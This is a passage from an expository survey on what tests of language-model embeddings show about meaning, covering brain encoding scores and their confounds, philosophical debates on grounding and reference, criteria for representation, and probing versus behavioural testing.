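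An encoding model takes the second route. For each voxel, a linear predictor learns weights that turn a model's vector into the voxel's activity. If *X* holds one vector per sentence and *y* the voxel's responses, ridge regression, the usual method, picks the weights β that minimise

$$\|y - X\beta\|^2 + \alpha\|\beta\|^2$$

The second term penalises large weights to limit overfitting. The tester then predicts responses to new text and compares the predictions with the real responses. The result, usually a correlation or the share of variation explained, is the model's brain score.

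*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) describes early encoding models as linear probes with brain activity as the label. Like any other probe, an encoding model can succeed for a trivial reason.

Studies of this kind generally report that language models predict brain activity well compared with other methods. *Do Large Language Models Think like the Brain?* (Lei, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared the layers of 14 models using scans of Mandarin speakers who had listened to *The Little Prince* for 99 minutes. In most models, the middle layers predicted brain activity best. Skean and colleagues found a similar pattern for text classification and clustering, so the middle layers may simply hold the most widely useful information.

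The correlations in individual brain regions were low, from about −0.05 to 0.15. Lei and colleagues also report that models with better sentence understanding predicted the brain better, with a correlation of 0.60 across models. But their test of understanding is doubtful. Given a Chinese sentence and five options, a model had to place the sentence closest to its English translation. Guessing would score 20 percent, the best model scored 31.4, and two scored below 8. The options counted as wrong included a passive paraphrase and a version with "beast" in place of "animal", so a model could lose points for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing.

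Positive results also come from methods other than encoding models. In *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?*, Ren, Jin and colleagues (2024) used RSA on 23 models and found that larger models and those trained on more data were more similar to fMRI data. The main question is what the models and the brain have in common when such scores rise.

### Sentence length, position and word content

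*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) re-examined three datasets behind an influential 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues. In one dataset, people read passages of three or four sentences and were scanned once after each sentence. GPT-2 XL had appeared to explain all the variation in these scans that was not due to noise.

The first problem was how the earlier studies had divided the data. fMRI signals change slowly, so scans from the same passage resemble each other. If sentences 1, 2 and 4 of a passage are in the training set and sentence 3 is in the test set, a predictor can do well just by identifying the passage. Feghhi and colleagues built features that recorded which scans were neighbours and contained no language. With shuffled data, these features predicted brain activity better than GPT-2 XL did.

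Keeping whole passages together removes this shortcut. It also reversed the pattern across layers, so that the middle layers did best instead of the early and late layers, which had done best with shuffled data.

*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* identifies eight studies that used shuffled data, and only one of them clearly said so. An open review of an earlier version (*Open reviews*, 2025) describes this error as affecting "a particular thread of papers", so it doesn't undermine every brain score.

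Feghhi and colleagues next asked how much of GPT-2 XL's success with intact passages they could reproduce with simpler features. They added the features one group at a time in two experiments, which used different passages and mostly different numbers of readers.

| Features | Share of GPT-2 XL's explained variation, experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39% | 61% |
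| Fixed word vectors added | 81% | 90% |
| Word senses added | 86% | 93% |
| Sentence structure added | 90% | 98% |

Sentence length and position in the passage alone accounted for 98 to 100 percent of what an *untrained* GPT-2 XL explained about brain responses. The embeddings reflect length because one step in each layer tends to give every token's vector a positive average, so the sum of these vectors grows with the length of the sentence. The position vectors also give sentences at the same place in a passage similar embeddings.

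These are shares of a small total, since GPT-2 XL alone explained only 3 to 4 percent of the variation in brain activity. Feghhi and colleagues also warn that the gap between simple features and language models may be larger in datasets with more scans per person.

### What context adds

That word vectors can reproduce most of a score doesn't tell us how much context adds to it. Researchers separate the two much as conditional probing does, by fitting three encoding models, one with each set of features and one with both. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026) gives the usual arithmetic. If *R*² is the share of variation explained on new data, the part unique to the language model *L*, when compared with word vectors *W*, is

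$$U_L = R^2_{L+W} - R^2_W$$

and the shared part is *R*²<sub>*L*</sub> + *R*²<sub>*W*</sub> − *R*²<sub>*L*+*W*</sub>. Suppose the language model explains 9 percent, the word vectors 8 percent, and both together 10 percent. Then 7 points are shared and only 2 are unique to the language model.

*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined the *Little Prince* brain scans in Mandarin, English and French. Each test used a complete run of about ten minutes that the predictor had not been trained on. BERT's contextual vectors explained some unique variation but did not consistently outperform fixed word vectors.

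Most pairs of BERT layers also showed no significant difference in most regions, even though the layers' vectors differed. This doesn't directly contradict Lei and colleagues, who used larger models and whole sentences. One larger model, Mistral, did show clearer differences between layers in some regions. The highest scores came from the primary auditory cortex, which processes sound. BERT received only text, so some of its success there probably reflects the timing of words in the recording.

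Other results suggest that meaning plays a larger role. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) split GPT-2 XL's hidden states into many features and sorted them by type. In layer 24, features labelled semantic uniquely accounted for 52 percent of the explained variation, while those labelled lexical uniquely accounted for none. This is evidence against an explanation based only on word identity, though a "semantic" feature could reflect the topic without reflecting who did what.

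*High-level visual representations in the human brain* compared captions of photographs with activity in visual brain regions. Embeddings of whole captions matched that activity better than averages of their word embeddings. The people in the scanner were looking at pictures, so word timing and position in a passage can't explain this advantage.

Results can depend on how strict the controls are. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) required a model's features to beat both a baseline and the best of several controls, such as random features or the model's own features shifted in time. Of 414 comparisons, 196 beat the baseline, but none met both requirements. Brain recordings from repeated sessions passed a related test when compared with each other, so the method could detect at least some real similarity.

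*Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) used the same three main datasets and found that 67 of 432 results survived its controls. So these datasets provide some evidence for prediction beyond simple features, but it is patchy.

### Neither necessary nor sufficient

A model can match brain activity without encoding meaning. The untrained GPT-2 XL had learned nothing about language but still predicted some brain activity, and when the data were shuffled, the features that only marked neighbouring scans predicted it better than the trained model did. Brain activity reflects sounds, the appearance of text, effort and attention as well as meaning, and a model can match any of these. Even a match based on meaning may reflect only the topic, as in the toy example.

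An embedding can capture meaning without matching brain data. A vector could encode thematic roles perfectly in a form that no brain uses, and a linear classifier or the model itself could still decode them. In the *eLife* study, GPT-4's direct similarity ratings had a correlation of 0.838 with people's ratings for pairs within a group, well above that of any embedding. People's ratings had almost no correlation with the brain data, although the raters clearly understood the sentences.

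The best evidence that brain alignment is in some sense necessary for representing language well comes from Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*. They further trained BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B to keep predicting words well while making brain activity hard to predict from the models' hidden states. Control models had the same training with the scans in scrambled order, so that the training would not remove real information about the brain. Probes on more than 200 datasets generally did worse on the brain-misaligned models than on the controls, especially for semantics and syntax. The effect was weaker in GPT-2, where it narrowly missed significance with one set of scans and gave inconsistent results with the other.

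Merlin and Toneva conclude that a language model needs brain alignment to maintain its linguistic competence. Their experiment shows that, in the models they tested, the information that predicts brain activity overlaps with the information that probes use. But information about words and grammar helps to predict brain activity, so a training method that removes whatever predicts this activity is likely to remove that information too. The probes could then fail because the information is missing or harder to read, whether or not its original form resembled anything in the brain.

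## What a passed test says about understanding

Suppose a model passes every kind of test described so far. Its vector for "cats chase dogs" is closer to the one for "cats pursue dogs" than to the one for "dogs chase cats", a probe can identify the agent in unfamiliar sentences, and editing the agent encoded in the vector changes the model's answer to "who is chasing?" Some philosophers would take this as good evidence that the model partly understands the sentence, and others would say it has no bearing on whether the model understands. In a 2022 survey cited by *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Which test results count as evidence depends largely on what understanding requires.

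### Why form might not be enough

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle described a person who knows no Chinese and sits in a room with a rulebook for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person follows the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, but still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, because a program works only with the shapes of symbols. A common reply is that the whole room might understand Chinese even if the person doesn't. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook, work outside the room, and still not know what any character means.

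Searle could accept every test result in the first paragraph. Suppose a tester examined the scratch paper of the person in the Chinese room, found a mark that always records who is chasing, and showed that changing the mark changes the reply. The person would be no closer to understanding Chinese. Internal tests can refute the claim that a model only looks up stored replies, but Searle's argument doesn't depend on that claim.

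Stevan Harnad's 1990 symbol grounding problem is narrower. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) explains that Harnad asked how symbols inside a machine could have meaning of their own, whether or not the machine understands anything. His example is someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads to more symbols and never to the things they stand for.

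Most embedding tests are limited because they compare a vector only with other vectors, labels or the model's next word. A probe that outputs "agent: cats" connects a vector to the word "cats", not to any cat. Harnad thought connecting symbols to sensory representations could solve this problem, so on his view matching sentences to pictures might be a more relevant test. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this only connects one representation to another and doesn't explain how the sensory representation comes to be about a cat.

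Bender and Koller (2020) make a similar argument about language models, using a thought experiment. Two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the signals, then cuts the cable and sends its own replies. They define meaning as a relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate. They argue that the octopus cannot learn this relation from the signals alone, because it has no access to the things the speakers write about or to anyone's intentions.

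In the original version, the octopus is eventually detected because it can't answer some questions well, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so in their version the people may never notice the switch. This change protects the argument from counterexamples but removes the prediction that made it testable. Good answers about new situations are evidence against the original prediction, but not against the claim that an undetectable octopus would still mean nothing by its words.

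### Meaning as relations between internal states

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) rejects the assumption that words get their meaning from the things they refer to. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine can exist. People who know what a postage stamp is could also make sense of one made of glass, or one that exists only online, even if they had never considered either. To them, a stamp is roughly something you pay for so that someone will deliver your letter. On this view, called conceptual role theory, the meaning of "stamp" lies largely in its relations to concepts such as payment, letter and delivery.

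The octopus then has part of the meaning of "coconut". It lacks the part that would let it pick out a coconut by sight, but people can also use the word "water" even if they can't identify water by its chemistry. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, and they accept that language models capture human concepts imperfectly.

Piantadosi and Hill argue that we can tell which meanings a system has only by examining how its internal states relate to each other, not from its architecture, training data or training goal. Their view makes internal tests directly relevant. They think text can teach a model the right relations because human concepts produced the text, just as measurements of the moon's movement can support a theory of gravity because gravity produced the movement. *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes a similar view to Pavlick (2023), that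 researchers should investigate the structure of the representations rather than try to settle it by thought experiment.

Not every relation between vectors is a conceptual role, though. Knowing what "violin" means includes knowing what follows from a sentence about a violin, and a cosine can't show the direction of an entailment. A high score for semantic similarity is therefore weak evidence even on Piantadosi and Hill's account. An edit that changes which conclusions a model draws would be better evidence. Some of Piantadosi and Hill's original support has also weakened, since they cite the 2021 brain study whose data Feghhi and colleagues re-examined.

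A deeper objection from Coelho Mollo and Millière is that many different networks of concepts could be internally consistent, and that relations alone don't determine which network fits our world. Cosine similarity shows the problem clearly. Suppose four colours have these vectors:

- red = (1, 0)
- yellow = (0, 1)
- green = (−1, 0)
- blue = (0, −1)

Reversing the sign of the first number makes red and green trade places, but every cosine between two colours stays the same. More generally, for any rotation or reflection *R*,

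$$\cos(Ru, Rv) = \cos(u, v)$$

You therefore can't tell from a table of similarities which vector stands for red. Real colours are less symmetrical, and a richer network would allow fewer such swaps, but some outside connection still has to determine which concept is which. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment that supplied this connection with a few examples. Given some colour words paired with numerical colour codes, GPT-3 could produce suitable codes for other colour words. Its existing relations between colour words were apparently good enough that a few examples helped to place the rest.

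### Can a text-trained model's words refer?

A different reply to the sceptics accepts that meaning requires reference but denies that a speaker needs any contact with the thing referred to. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine a student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano, whereas ants that happened to trace the same words in sand would say nothing.

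Luke's only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel better, so his beliefs can't connect the name to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen explain the connection by Luke's membership in a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano, a view philosophers call externalism. The use of the name in a language model's training text also goes back to Peano. Whether the model's words refer then depends on whether it belongs to such a community in the relevant sense, which Mandelkern and Linzen leave open. Belonging may require at least an implicit intention to use words as the community does. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) emphasizes this requirement and notes that a speaker can intend to refer to something while knowing nothing about it, so externalism still requires intention even though it doesn't require knowledge.

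Embedding tests can contribute little to this debate. Mandelkern and Linzen recall Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet studies chemistry, the two planets' books could be identical. Models trained on each planet's books from the same starting values would then end up with the same vectors. If externalism is right, "water" could still refer to H₂O in one model's output and XYZ in the other's, and no test that examines only the vectors could detect the difference.

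Coelho Mollo and Millière defend reference in a way that gives internal states a larger part. They distinguish connections to the world from connections to the senses, to other words, to common ground in conversation, and to stored facts. They argue that only the first can solve the grounding problem. The published version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for an internal state to refer to something:

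- The state carries information about the thing through some causal connection, which may be indirect.
- A history of selection, which can include training, has given the state the function of carrying that information.

The first condition is fairly easy to meet, since people who interact with the world wrote the training text. Most people also know about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written. For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning that rewards factual accuracy, because whether an answer is true depends on the world, while a next-word prediction only has to match the text. In a 2026 post for the Brains Blog, they add, more tentatively, that word prediction alone may sometimes be enough, most plausibly in formal domains such as board games.

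A probe can help establish the first condition, but the second depends on how the model was trained, which matters when comparing kinds of model. Contrastive training rewards an embedding model for placing related texts together, whether or not the texts are true. Such training can therefore improve a model's scores on similarity tests without giving us more reason to think the model refers to anything.

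*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what reference achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that having internal states with content may be an important step towards understanding, but does not imply that a system understands language, has a mind or is conscious.

### When a vector represents something

Smoke carries information about fire, but it doesn't represent fire until someone uses it as a sign. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) makes the same distinction for artificial systems. A state can have high mutual information with something without representing it. Representation also requires the system to use the state in a way that depends on what the state is about.

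Carrying information can even be too strict a requirement for representation. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) explain that for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that something is true only if the probability that it is true, given the state and certain background conditions, is 1. This would rule out error. Because representations can be wrong, they must require only a looser connection to the facts, such as the one a probe with 90 percent accuracy detects.

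Harding's 2023 account combines three conditions: a system's state carries information about a property, the system uses that information for a task, and the state can misrepresent the property. Two results from earlier sections fare differently under these conditions. Ravichander and colleagues read tense from a network whose task didn't require it, while Feng and Steinhardt swapped the tags that linked people to countries in LLaMA-30B.

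| Condition | Tense | Tags for people and countries |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Met: a probe could read it | Met: matching tags mark who lives where |
| Use | Not shown: tense could not help with the network's task | Met: swapping the countries' tags made the answers wrong |
| Misrepresentation | Not shown: a wrong label may be the probe's own mistake | Met in edited runs: the tags put Alice in Thailand, contrary to the text, and the model answered accordingly |

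The tags are much better evidence of representation than tense is. However, the tester caused the errors in the last row, and it would be more convincing to find that mismatched tags had preceded the model's ordinary mistakes. Tags also count as accurate when they match the text, so if the text were wrong about where Alice lives, accurate tags would repeat the mistake.

*Representation in large language models* disputes the third condition, arguing that a test for representation need not include the possibility of error because representation and misrepresentation don't explain success and failure by themselves. Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree, because a state that could never be wrong would be a mere correlate. In practice, a tester loses little by checking for errors, since if a state's errors predict the model's errors, that is also good evidence that the model uses the state.

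The use condition is hard to apply to sentence embeddings because it requires naming the system that uses the vector. A language model doesn't normally calculate the average of its hidden states, so it can't use that average. A search engine does use it, but only to calculate cosine similarity. If a probe reads roles from an averaged vector but those roles don't affect the search results, the vector doesn't meet Harding's condition in either system. By contrast, the language model uses the last token's final hidden state to predict the next word.

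### From concepts to propositions and attitudes

Finding that a model represents cats, dogs and chasing doesn't show what it represents about them. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes concepts from propositions, which can be true or false. For example, the same two concepts are active in "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans", so a list of active concepts wouldn't distinguish them. Tests of thematic roles and negation check whether a model represents such differences. Chalmers includes Li and colleagues' work on beakers and Feng and colleagues' propositional probes among existing attempts to read propositions from a model.

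Chalmers also separates a proposition from the attitude a system takes towards it. A person can believe that it is raining, want it to rain, or merely suppose that it is. A vector for "cats chase dogs" could represent the right event without showing whether the model treats the sentence as fact, fiction or hypothesis. To find out, a tester could place the sentence after "It is true that", "It is false that" and "Suppose that", then check which internal differences affect the model's later answers.

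Even this would not require a mind in Chalmers's terms. He allows "generalized" attitudes, which a simple thermostat can have when it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70. With this broader category, researchers can study a model's goals and how it represents the world without first settling whether it has beliefs in the human sense. On this account, attributing a proposition to a model is a much weaker claim than saying the model understands it.

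### Three tiers of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from the idea that understanding consists in grasping connections. They distinguish three tiers of understanding and look for a mechanism behind each.

The lowest tier is conceptual understanding, which connects different descriptions of the same thing. The main example is a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet's hidden states that is active whether the input names the Golden Gate Bridge, describes it in another language or shows a picture of it. Only that bridge produces the direction's strongest responses. When researchers fixed the direction's activity at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model's output was "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." The result shows that the direction affects the output, although such an extreme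 edit probably creates a state that ordinary text never produces.

State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts and tracks changes. The best evidence for it comes from Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It never saw a board or the rules, but it reliably predicted legal moves, even after openings missing from its training data. Linear probes recovered the board almost perfectly when researchers labelled the discs "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move, but failed when the labels were black or white. When researchers edited the model's internal representation of the board, the model chose moves that were legal only on the edited board.

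One objection is that a classifier might detect a jet stream in the numbers of a climate simulation, but few people would say the simulation understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz reply that Othello-GPT's internal board is easy to read, resembles a real board in its layout, and changes the model's moves when edited. This reply is only partly convincing. Changing the winds in a climate model would also change its forecast, so causal influence doesn't distinguish the two cases. The evidence from layout is even weaker, because other researchers found traces of a board-like layout even with probes trained on random projections of the moves.

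Principled understanding connects many facts through one rule. A one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so that 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. It first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 percent. Inside, researchers found that the network treated numbers as angles and combined them with a standard formula:

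$$\cos(\omega(a+b)) = \cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) - \sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b)$$

Here ω is 2π*k*/113, and *k* is the number of turns the full range of numbers makes around the circle. The network scores each possible answer *c* by cos(ω(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest for the correct answer. With *k* = 1, the correct answer, 13, scores 1, but 12 and 14 still score 0.998. A larger *k* separates neighbours better but gives high scores to some more distant numbers, so the network adds the scores from five values of *k*.

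The tests of sentence meaning fit these tiers loosely. Placing paraphrases close together is evidence for the lowest tier, and tracking the contents of beakers is evidence for the middle one. The closest counterpart to the highest tier is McCoy and colleagues' finding that one rule for combining words and roles also predicted the effects of edits on combinations that weren't used to fit it.

Beckmann and Queloz themselves raise the most practical objection. Language models run many mechanisms in parallel, from general rules to memorised phrases, and the output depends on their combined effect. In one example, a mechanism that follows the logical form of an argument is outweighed by others that respond to whether the premises sound plausible. Finding a good mechanism therefore doesn't show that it determined the answer to a given question.

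They also distinguish crystallised understanding, which training has fixed in the weights, from fluid understanding, which involves finding a new rule while solving a problem. They considered models weaker at fluid understanding, but that judgement is dated because models have improved so much since. In any case, probes for familiar properties mainly test crystallised understanding.

Searle would reject the starting point, because the person in his Chinese room could also follow the formula for adding angles without understanding addition. The tiers are more useful for describing what a model can do with information than for settling whether it understands.

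### A standard limited to the sentence

Denning and colleagues propose a narrower standard, under which a model only has to extract what the sentence itself says. A model meets this standard for "the tiger punched the panther" if it works out who punched whom. It doesn't have to know what a tiger looks like, judge whether the event is likely, or infer what the panther will do next.

Denning and colleagues point out that the human brain regions that process language are largely distinct from those involved in perception, common-sense reasoning and logic. Failing to reason about a sentence therefore doesn't show a failure to understand its wording, just as someone who can't paint a copy of a picture may still have seen it clearly. They consider thematic roles a fair test because people work them out mainly with the language system and need them to understand even simple sentences.

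The standard suits sentence embeddings well because it is specific enough to test, but it leaves the grounding problem open. Bender and Koller could agree that a model has identified the puncher and still deny that "tiger" means anything to it. The brain evidence doesn't settle that disagreement, since it shows how people divide up the work of understanding, not what would make a model's words meaningful.

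Denning and colleagues collected human judgments partly because it was unclear how automatically and accurately people infer roles when plausibility doesn't help. A model that occasionally confuses two plausible agents may therefore be making a human-like mistake.

### When vectors and answers disagree

Some models in Mikami and Yanaka's Japanese study generally answered questions about "only" correctly, although their embeddings gave the contradictory sentence the higher cosine similarity. Both results are possible because judging overall similarity and answering a question about one detail are different tasks. A person who fully understands "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" might still call them similar, since both are about the same animals and activity.

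If a model answers correctly but the cosines between its embeddings don't reflect the distinction, the embedding fails for any purpose that relies on cosines. The model itself may still represent the distinction in a few dimensions, at particular tokens, or only after it reads the question. It may also have used a shortcut, such as picking the noun that more often does the chasing. A tester can rule out that shortcut by using sentences that still make sense with the nouns swapped and asking about both participants. The tester can then use a probe to find where the model represents the distinction, and edit that representation to see whether the answer changes.

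The opposite conflict occurs when vectors separate two meanings but the answers are wrong, as when Dawlah and colleagues' probes identified roles more accurately than Qwen3.6-27B did in its answers. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The model represents the roles but uses them too weakly when it answers.
- The question itself causes the difficulty, perhaps because of its wording.
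- The probe learned patterns from its training sentences that the model doesn't use.

For negation, Yoon and colleagues found that strengthening the neurons' response reduced the errors, which supports the first kind of explanation. By Harding's standard, a model represents the roles for the task of answering that question only if it uses them to answer it. A model that doesn't might still use them for something else, such as choosing the next verb.

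### Asking a model or reading its states

In the 1970s, Donald Davidson and David Lewis disagreed about the value of internal evidence for working out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings from scratch. As Chalmers explains, Davidson's interpreter could use only the stranger's behaviour, while Lewis's started from all the physical facts. Testing a model with prompts follows Davidson's approach, while using probes and interventions is closer to Lewis's.

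Denning and colleagues give several reasons to prefer testing a model's internal states over its answers to prompts. A model asked for the agent of a sentence has to understand the question and the word "agent" as well as the sentence, so a wrong answer may have nothing to do with roles. A right answer may come from a memorised template. Results can also change with the wording of the prompt, which makes it hard to tell whether the prompt was bad or the model's grasp of the sentence was fragile.

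Behavioural tests also can't, even in principle, establish how a system produces its answers. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, later called Blockhead, that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a huge table. Its answers could be perfect, and only inspecting its workings would reveal the table. Beckmann and Queloz use the same example to explain why evidence about mechanisms matters for language models.

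But the results of reading a model's internal states can depend on the layer, token, pooling rule and probe, just as its answers can depend on the wording of the prompt. Answers at least show what the whole system can do, and a tester can make them less dependent on wording by asking the same question in several ways and in ordinary language, such as "Who got punched?"

A tester can combine probing with behavioral tests by comparing their errors. Suppose a probe and the model's answers are each wrong on 10 percent of a set of sentences. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 1 percent. If both are wrong on 8 percent, the answers may depend on the information that the probe reads. Those sentences might also be hard for any method, so the tester should compare sentences of similar length and structure, then edit the model's representations of the sentences it got wrong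 so that they encode the correct roles. If the model's answers become right, and random edits of the same size don't help, the original errors probably came from misrepresenting who did what.
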